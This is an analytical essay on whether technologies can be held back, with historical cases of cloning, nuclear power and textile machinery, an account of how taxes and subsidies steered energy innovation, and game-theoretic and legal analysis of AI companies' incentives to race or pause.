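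Legal restrictions partly explain why no one is known to have cloned a human baby. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also banned it. The United States never passed a federal ban, but it withheld federal money, several states passed laws against it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that anyone trying it would need its permission. Low success rates in animals were also discouraging. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. To clone the macaques they announced in January 2018, Chinese researchers put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving babies. At similar success rates, a doctor trying to clone a human would face ruin long before a healthy child was born.

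Scientists have cloned monkeys, so biology does not rule out cloning primates. Low demand better explains the absence of human cloning, because infertile couples can usually use in vitro fertilisation or donors instead. Human cloning therefore falls under the Mechanize essay's rule about substitutes and is weak evidence against inevitability.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants inherit, is harder to hold back because the tools are cheap and many laboratories have them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since late 2015 from considering applications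 for trials of it.

He Jiankui got past every norm against creating gene-edited babies, and a third edited child followed the first two. By the end of 2025, nobody was publicly known to have repeated his experiment. Investors may change that. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised money to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If editing becomes safe enough to sell, the restraint of the past few years may turn out to have only delayed its use.

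### Nuclear power in three countries

France, the United States and Germany all had the engineers, money and reactor designs for nuclear power, so their histories are close to an experiment. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, compares what they did.

France had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government announced the Messmer Plan, a huge programme to build nuclear plants, without public or parliamentary debate. Anti-nuclear protests were large but achieved far less than elsewhere. France now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

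The US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but only 104 were running that year. Local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s and grew into national organisations, which never won a national ban. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Only two reactors started after 1978, both in Georgia, have been completed.

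Germany started no new nuclear plants after 1982 but still got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, protests broke out across Germany, and Angela Merkel's government decided to close every reactor. The last shut in April 2023. Shutting half of them cost about $1.6 billion a year in extra running costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement plants killed about 1,100 people a year. Avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk saved about $0.2 billion a year.

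Heninger's estimate for the United States is larger but less certain. Heninger assumes that nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal under better rules. Moving a fifth of American supply, about 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year and prevent around 20,000 deaths. But coal provided only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so nuclear would have to replace nearly all of it. The direct saving from replacing natural gas is close to zero.

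Sources disagree about how much of the American nuclear stall was due to policy. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* says the basic reason is that plants are too expensive to build. Heninger would partly agree, but thinks regulation made them expensive. France's experience gives the Roosevelt Institute's view some support. *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025), by the American technology policy institute ITIF, says Flamanville 3, a reactor in Normandy, took 17 years and cost between €13.2 billion and €23.7 billion, even though the French government wanted it. ITIF blames an over-complicated design, bad organisation and the loss of skilled builders.

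The two explanations overlap. AI Impacts notes that reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when rules and opposition reduced orders and slowed the companies' learning. A country that stops building reactors for twenty years may lose the knowledge to build them. South Korea kept building, and its construction costs are about a quarter of those in the United States.

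Whatever the right split, this is a single-actor choice, because one government could decide whether its country had nuclear power. Leakage was modest because nobody can move a national electricity supply abroad, and it mostly took the form of more coal and gas burned in Germany.

### Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery

Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine and tried to keep the machines to itself. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools used to make cotton and linen, adding to earlier rules for wool and silk, and it widened the list over the next dozen years. Other laws barred skilled workers from emigrating and set a penalty of £500 and a year in prison for anyone who recruited them. The cotton manufacturers who supported the ban expected foreign rivals to stay far behind without British machines or mechanics.

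Other countries did not stay behind Britain in textile machinery for long. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill, memorised the designs and sailed for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning frames running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented them. Lieven Bauwens smuggled spinning machinery to Ghent in the late 1790s, and William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was soon building machines in what is now Belgium. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, memorised what he could of the power loom, and had looms working in Massachusetts within about two years of his return.

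The ban may still have caused some delay. Albert Gallatin, the US Treasury Secretary, reported in 1810 that American cotton mills had about 8,000 spindles before 1808 and 31,000 by the end of 1809. Britain had more than four million. But the American increase came straight after President Jefferson's embargo of December 1807 cut off British cloth. Slater had solved the technical problem 17 years earlier, which suggests that cheap imports had held American mills back more than any shortage of machines.

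British machine makers, who wanted foreign customers, also lobbied against the ban. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, began to license some machinery exports in 1825, and repealed the remaining restrictions in 1843. At best, the ban delayed the spread of the machines. Thousands of workers knew how they worked, foreign buyers paid well for that knowledge, and customs officers were unlikely to recognise a dismantled loom packed among other goods. American controls on exporting encryption ran into similar trouble in the 1990s.

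### How far can the list be trusted?

A list of restrained technologies is incomplete because, as Maas points out, it contains only documented cases. If officials considered a weapon and quietly dropped it, historians may have no record of the decision. Some abandoned technologies may never have looked like real options to anyone alive today.

The errors that make restraint look easier are at least as serious. Someone collecting examples of restraint has less reason to record the bans that failed, so we can't work out the success rate from the 160 cases. Some of the cases were bad ideas that would have died anyway. A ban that is secretly violated also looks like a success until someone exposes the violation. A survey written in 1978 would have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that gave up germ weapons. Governments can also reverse any restriction later, as the FAA's plan to lift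 the supersonic ban shows.

Forecasts made in advance avoid part of this problem, because forecasters choose the cases before anyone knows the result. Kennedy's numbers, the CIA's ten candidates and the Atomic Energy Commission's 1,000 reactors were all far too high. But these three forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong, and people comment less on those that came true, such as forecasts of the jet airliner or the mobile phone.

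### What the successes had in common, and what AI shares

Five conditions recur in the cases where restraint held. They are rough judgements, and no case has all of them.

| | Few producers | Harm people could see | Good substitute | Compliance checkable | Little profit along the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly: an ally's protection | Mostly | Yes |
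| Biological weapons | No | Partly | Yes, for nuclear powers | No | Yes |
| Cloning and embryo editing | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, so far |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Textile machinery | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Frontier AI's small number of producers is the feature that most favours holding it back. A handful of companies train the strongest models, and they depend on an even more concentrated chip industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that monitoring AI chips is feasible largely because making them is so complex and centralised. The agreement it proposes would also ban research into making chips that nobody could track, since chipmaking might not stay that way.

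Governments could check compliance with limits on AI training, but it would be difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a system in which governments move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to make sure they go nowhere else. Running existing models would stay legal. Inspectors would have a harder job than the IAEA's because the same hardware has many harmless uses, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. A data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise.

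AI has not caused harm comparable to Hiroshima or Chernobyl. Accidents have changed policy quickly before. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* notes that Italy halted its nuclear programme in 1987 after a referendum spurred by Chernobyl. But such changes aren't necessarily sensible. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, when it was at least as good a reason to build safer reactors.

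The biggest difference is probably that AI brings in money during development. A country building a bomb pays for years before it gets anything, so its government can cancel the project without angering customers. AI companies sell each model while they develop the next one. A reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post that applies the history of nuclear power to AI, objected that a company can train and deploy a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules. Nuclear power is the only case in the table where governments gave up a commercial product, and even there most of the benefit was spread thinly across electricity customers and people with healthier lungs.

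Maas concedes most of this. *Paths Untaken* lists features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion. It judges that AI has these features weakly or not at all, and lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. Maas still thinks the record of restraint is better than people at the time expected or rational self-interest would predict.

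Norms can also hold a technology back, and Korzekwa gives them more weight than treaties. Regulators lean towards refusal because they get blamed for approving something harmful and little credit for approving something useful. Companies obey them partly because defying a safety regulator would badly damage their reputation. Scientists can close off a field while it is small. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI is well past the stage when a few senior researchers could close it off, because thousands of people have built careers on it.

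Korzekwa's last worry is that partial restraint works better for some technologies than for others. If nuclear waste is the problem, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants roughly halves the problem. Partial restraint would also help with AI harms that grow with use, such as fraud or the displacement of workers. It would do much less about a single system that could cause a global disaster, because the danger would remain even if only one developer continued.

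## Can taxes, subsidies and rules change what gets invented?

Governments can change the course of a technology by making a different one more profitable, without having to stop anything. Inventors tend to work on whatever prices, taxes and rules make profitable, which economists call directed technical change. The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something businesses need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

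### Why a temporary policy can last

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out when a temporary policy would be enough to redirect research for good. Their model has two industries, one clean and one dirty, and each scientist works for whichever promises more profit. Let each letter below stand for the clean industry's value divided by the dirty industry's:

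π = η × p^(1/(1−α)) × L × A

π is the expected profit from research, η is the chance that a project succeeds, p is the price of the industry's product, L is the number of workers in the industry, and A is the quality of its machines as a result of earlier research. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on machines. Scientists prefer clean research when π is above 1.

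A better machine is worth more when the industry's product sells at a high price, and a large industry buys more machines. Past research matters because scientists improve on the best machine they already have, so the same percentage improvement is worth more in the more advanced industry. These forces can conflict, because the less advanced industry usually has the higher price but is also smaller.

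Which force is stronger depends on how easily buyers switch between the two products, measured by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 4, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of clean energy cuts its relative use by about 4 percent. Once prices and employment have adjusted, π is roughly η × A^((1−α)(ε−1)). When ε is above 1, the more advanced industry therefore attracts the scientists, and their work extends its lead, so they stay.

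As a made-up example, suppose α is one third, ε is 4, and scientists are equally likely to succeed in either industry. The exponent on A is then 2. If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, clean research earns about a quarter as much (0.5²), so a government has to add a little over three dollars to every dollar of clean profit to attract the scientists. If it does, and clean machines then improve by 5 percent a year while dirty ones don't improve, clean machines are better after 15 years. The subsidy can then end because clean research pays more without it.

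The longer the government waits, the longer the subsidy has to last. If it does nothing for about 14 years while dirty machines keep improving at 5 percent a year, clean machines will be only a quarter as good, and the subsidy will have to last 29 years. The economy also grows more slowly during the catch-up, because scientists are improving machines that few people use yet.

The optimistic result holds only if the products are close substitutes. In this example, the elasticity of substitution, ε, must be at least 1.5 for a temporary subsidy to stop dirty production from growing. Between 1 and 1.5, research moves to the clean industry but dirty output keeps rising, so the policy has to be permanent. Below 1, people need both products together, scientists work on whichever lags behind, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. The model also assumes that clean research builds only on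 earlier clean research. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results still hold if the two industries borrow some ideas from each other, but the more one can borrow, the less a head start matters.

### What happened to patents

Researchers can test this with patents, which record what people were working on and when. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, compared American patents from 1970 to 1994 with energy prices. The study measured each technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications, so that a general boom or slump in patenting would not distort the results. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports the study's main result, which is that a 10 percent rise in energy prices raised patenting in 11 energy technologies by about 3.5 percent in the long run, with more than half of the effect coming within five years.

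That response was fairly small, and it faded. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp argues that this happened because the easy discoveries ran out, and later energy patents were indeed less likely to be cited by other inventors. He estimates that new technology accounted for only about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise, with the rest coming from people using existing options differently.

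All American firms faced much the same oil shocks, so something else in those years could have affected both prices and patents. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) got around much of this problem by comparing car-industry firms with one another. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and a German tax rise affects a firm that sells mostly in Germany more than one that sells mostly in the United States. The study calculated a fuel price for each of 3,412 patent holders, weighted by where it had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985, and followed its inventions from 1986 to 2005.

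A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. Firms also tended to keep working on the technology they knew. Those with 10 percent more past clean patents produced about 3 percent more new ones, and those with 10 percent more past combustion engine patents produced 5 to 6 percent more new ones.

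The clean-car result is less solid than the headline finding implies. In a check covering 15 years instead of 20, fuel prices had no significant effect on clean patents under two of the three estimation methods. The effect also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted hybrids as improved combustion cars. Government research subsidies and emission standards had no clear effect in the main results. The evidence that expensive fuel discouraged combustion-engine research is somewhat stronger.

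Aghion and colleagues also projected the stocks of clean and dirty knowledge forward. With fuel prices held at their 2005 level, clean technology caught up with dirty only well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices, about as large as the one in the 1990s, brought the date forward to 2020. They describe these projections as a rough exploration, not precise forecasts. Clean technology catches up in both cases, so a tax that raised fuel prices would mainly change the date.

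Rules can steer research, as prices can. In 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate replacements. Patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to those on hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. A second method, which weighted the comparison chemicals to match the replacements more closely, put the increases at about 135 and 180 percent. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but both methods found a large rise.

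Chemists had known most of the substitutes for CFCs since the 1930s, and one was already in large-scale production before the Montreal Protocol. But companies still had to test the chemicals for toxicity, find cheap ways to make them and redesign equipment to use them. Manufacturers had dropped their research around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. Patent data also count against the common belief that the protocol succeeded because companies already had the substitutes. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them in 1987, but Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually and that the increase became statistically clear only in 1989.

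The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban products made with them, so companies had little to gain by moving factories abroad. Its first target was only a 50 percent cut by 1998. As the research progressed, governments extended this to a complete ban through agreements in 1990 and 1992. By contrast, the American ban on CFC spray cans in 1978 led to hardly any patents on these substitutes, probably because manufacturers could simply switch to pumps.

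The details of a rule can determine what inventors try to improve. Before 1990, American law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur from their smoke. According to Popp, inventors patented many ways to run scrubbers more cheaply but did not make them remove more sulphur, since nobody gained from exceeding 90 percent. The 1990 Clean Air Act let plants trade permits to pollute, which made every extra ton removed worth money. The number of scrubber patents fell, but scrubbers removed more sulphur, and in 1995 plants installed 11 that removed at least 95 percent.

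### Solar power

Solar panels show what happens when governments keep up the pressure for decades. In 1976 a panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity, in 2019 dollars. High oil prices had already drawn in inventors, and American solar patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. In an earlier draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) suspected that part of this first wave was existing know-how that companies brought out once prices made it worth selling. Then oil got cheaper, and federal money for energy research fell sharply after President Reagan took office in 1981. Panels kept improving, but in 2000 they still cost about $5 per watt, far too much for ordinary electricity supply.

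From April 2000, Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act required grid companies to connect anyone with solar panels and buy their electricity at a guaranteed price, called a feed-in tariff. The price was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Each installation kept its price for 20 years, but the price for new installations fell every year, so manufacturers had to keep cutting costs to keep their customers. Electricity users paid the extra cost through a surcharge on their bills. Germany added more than 7 gigawatts of solar capacity in each year from 2010 to 2012, several times what the whole world had in 2000.

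Much of the equipment came from China. Shi Zhengrong, who had studied solar cells in Australia, founded the manufacturer Suntech in 2001 with backing from the city of Wuxi, and sold most of its panels abroad. Other Chinese companies followed, helped by cheap land, local government support and, around 2010, credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars from the state-owned China Development Bank. When European demand weakened, China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in new solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and held over 80 percent of every stage of production.

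Solar panel prices barely moved between 2004 and 2008, because German and Spanish demand had outrun the supply of purified silicon. New silicon plants and Chinese factories then opened at about the same time, and by 2012 a panel cost about $1 per watt. In 2019 it cost less than 40 cents, and by 2024 wholesale buyers were paying around 10 cents.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT studied why solar panel costs fell 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60 percent of the fall to policies that expanded the market, which led to larger factories, more private research and more manufacturing experience. Government-funded research explains part of the remainder. Their method uses an engineering model to trace changes in cost, so it can't show what would have happened without the subsidies.

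### Would it have happened anyway?

Panel prices have fallen by roughly 20 percent each time total production has doubled. World solar capacity grew from a little over 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 100 in 2012, which is more than six doublings. That implies a price fall of about three quarters, close to the actual one. If production drove the fall, prices would have dropped later without German customers. But causation also runs the other way, because people buy more panels when panels get cheaper. Some production would also have continued without Germany, for satellites, remote telephone masts and subsidized Japanese rooftops. The safest conclusion is that policy made solar power cheap sooner, probably by many years, though nobody can say exactly how many.

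Subsidies and rules helped turn solar panels and alternatives to CFCs into practical substitutes. They weren't practical when panels cost $106 per watt and the alternative refrigerants cost several times as much as CFCs. Barnett and colleagues would reply that energy was easy to steer because it already had substitutes. At those prices the substitutes weren't practical, but electricity from a panel runs the same refrigerator as electricity from coal, so solar power had to win only on price and reliability. In the model's terms, ε was high before any subsidy.

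Germany paid a lot for this. The surcharge peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and the government kept it until 2022. Part of that went to wind and biomass, but the early solar contracts were among the most expensive. Germany could have waited for cheaper panels, though somebody had to buy the expensive ones first. Energy research can repay its cost several times over. Popp estimated that the median energy patent eventually saved energy-intensive industries $14.5 million, against about $2.25 million of research per patent. That figure comes from industries where savings were likely, and it doesn't show that feed-in tariffs were the cheapest way to get the inventions.

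German manufacturers did badly. Q-Cells, for a time the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. The tariff largely failed as industrial policy because the factories moved to where costs were lower. It still worked as a way of getting cheap clean power, because panels made in China cut emissions in Germany just as well as German ones. The leakage spread the technology, which would be a problem for a government trying to keep a technology from spreading.

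### What carries over to AI

Taxes, subsidies and rules should also influence AI research, because companies choose projects partly by what customers, tax codes and regulators reward. A large public buyer could enlarge the market for tools that help nurses or teachers do more, and taxes on machines and labour affect how much a company gains by replacing staff. Drago argues for acting early, because the market for tools that help workers is strongest while ordinary people still earn enough to buy them. The comparison with solar power is weaker in other respects. Governments can tax carbon or count panels, but they can't easily tell whether a general-purpose model will automate a job or help the person doing it, since the same model may do both. Research on one use also improves the other, whereas clean and dirty energy knowledge were separate enough for a temporary subsidy to have lasting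 effects. Energy inventors took about five years to show half of their response, which is a long time in AI. And cheap solar power reduces emissions by displacing coal, but a safer or more helpful AI system doesn't necessarily displace a dangerous one, because a developer may want the dangerous one for what only it can do. Taxes and subsidies are therefore more promising for influencing how AI affects jobs than for preventing a particular capability from appearing.

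## Do AI companies have to race one another?

The claim that AI companies have to race is about earnings, which taxes and subsidies can change. On this view, a company that slows down to make its models safer will lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, so nobody slows down, even if the people in charge would prefer to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such an agreement is hard to reach and what would make it easier.

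### A game with two companies

Companies A and B face the same kind of choice as in the earlier racing game, with new invented scores (A's first):

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A goes fast | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each again does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 3 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

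Suppose a regulator reliably imposes a fine of p points on any company that goes fast. Against a careful rival, going fast then scores 8 − p, which is worse than the 6 for being careful if p is above 2. Against a fast rival, it scores 3 − p, which is worse than the 0 for being careful if p is above 3. So going fast is better whatever the rival does if the fine is below 2, and being careful is better whatever the rival does if the fine is above 3.

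When the fine p is between 2 and 3, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful is worth 6q to A and going fast is worth 8q + 3(1 − q) − p, so A prefers to be careful when q is greater than 3 − p. A has to be more than 80 percent sure that B will be careful if the fine is 2.2, but only more than 20 percent sure if it is 2.8. A smaller fine is enough when the companies trust each other more.

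A disaster that hurts both companies works differently from a fine. Suppose that if either company goes fast, there is a probability d that a disaster wipes out both companies' earnings. A company that goes fast against a careful rival can then expect to earn 8(1 − d), which is less than the 6 it would earn by being careful if d is above 25 percent. But a company that goes fast against a fast rival can expect to earn 3(1 − d), which is more than the 0 it would earn by being careful. The risk of disaster can therefore give a company a reason to be careful if its rival is careful too, but not if its rival goes fast.

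### What the formal models add

The formal work mostly goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much it minds losing.

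Suppose two teams know each other's skill, one is ahead by Δ, and each chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ, for an expected score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is how much a team minds losing. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e equal to 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the teams mind losing half as much, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can add to the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill.

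Teams in the 2016 model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each can decide when to stop but can't restart. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing more advanced technology also risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is.

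Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each company sees at once when the other stops. In that case, neither company goes beyond the point where it would stop if it expected its rival to stand still from then on. A company with that expectation would continue only as long as the percentage gain in profit from a little more development was greater than the risk of disaster. Each company is willing to stop by that point because it knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. Both companies still go at least as far as a company would if its rival had never started.

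Those two limits can be far apart, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Two companies share a fixed pool of customers in proportion to how appealing their products are, and each year of development makes a product about 1.5 times as appealing. The annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points for every year of development. A company whose rival never started would stop after about 3.7 years, with 81 percent of the customers and a 13 percent chance that a disaster had happened by then. Two evenly matched companies could keep going for up to ten years, by which time the chance of a disaster would be 63 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find that the two limits are closer together in several versions of their model.

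The results get worse when companies learn late that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, it is possible that neither company ever stops, which makes disaster certain. If it is short, both stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to go first. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each company suspects that its rival will never stop. With little trust, the race always ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping immediately is also possible, and with a lot of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can backfire, because a company that might have stopped unprompted may instead wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

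Armstrong and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's skill. *Racing to Ruin* finds that it mostly becomes less dangerous when a company knows whether its rival has stopped. These findings don't conflict, since they concern different information. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company has stopped training without telling its rivals how good its models are.

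*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI companies that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading company's technology is ahead of it. Pacing means limiting AI progress so that it stays level with safety research. Only racing is stable if the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is stable if the risk is high. In between, both are stable. Faster safety research and more weight on future profits both favour pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models until release, because one company can build a large lead before its rival responds.

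In this model, even an agreement between companies might not be enough. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both companies race and by 10 percent when both keep to the speed of safety research. The companies then prefer racing together to pacing together unless the risk of disaster is above 10 percent a year. At 5 percent, they would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. Most people outside the companies would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk than 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies lose only their profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier if the companies cared about the losses to everyone else.

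### An experiment on falling behind

In the models, companies calculate correctly, so it helps to see how people play a similar game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and earned 1 point if the rival was also Safe, or 0.6 if not. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 or 2 points respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

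The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser kept the points from each round whatever choices they had made.

These rules reward a very small lead. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that single choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the expected score is about 99. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7. Real AI markets are probably less extreme, since several companies have stayed near the frontier at once and all have customers.

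Fernández Domingos and Han's results didn't support the main predictions they had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round.

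The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, but the difference was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and the patterns are only correlations because the rivals' choices weren't controlled. The results still fit the idea that a company's caution depends on how cautious its rivals seem.

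Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe at similar overall rates responded quite differently to their opponents, and some could recite the rules but did not keep track of the score. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave.

### What sets the payoffs

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could easily see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output,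 because competitors would be promising not to develop and release products.

The legal risk depends on the form of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that the others will stop. A formal agreement gives that assurance but carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Judging by the models, a pause holds only if companies can see each other stop and lose something if they cheat. According to Felstead, those same features help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement.

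Arguing that a pause is good for safety might not protect AI companies from antitrust law. A professional association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who needn't follow federal policy. Felstead argues that these legal risks may also deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information.

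The government could fix much of this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason, as Lawfare has suggested. They have already opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors. Congress could go further and require companies to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying the law. But changing antitrust law wouldn't remove the temptation to go fast. In the table, A would still gain 2 points by breaking an agreement.

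Investors add to that temptation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share offering described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy at such prices are paying mostly for future growth, which a long pause would put at risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. But OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

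A company's legal form can partly protect its managers from this pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's articles of incorporation put benefiting humanity above building advanced AI itself, and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". But both companies still compete at the frontier. These legal forms may let managers slow down without betraying their shareholders, but they don't make rivals slow down too.

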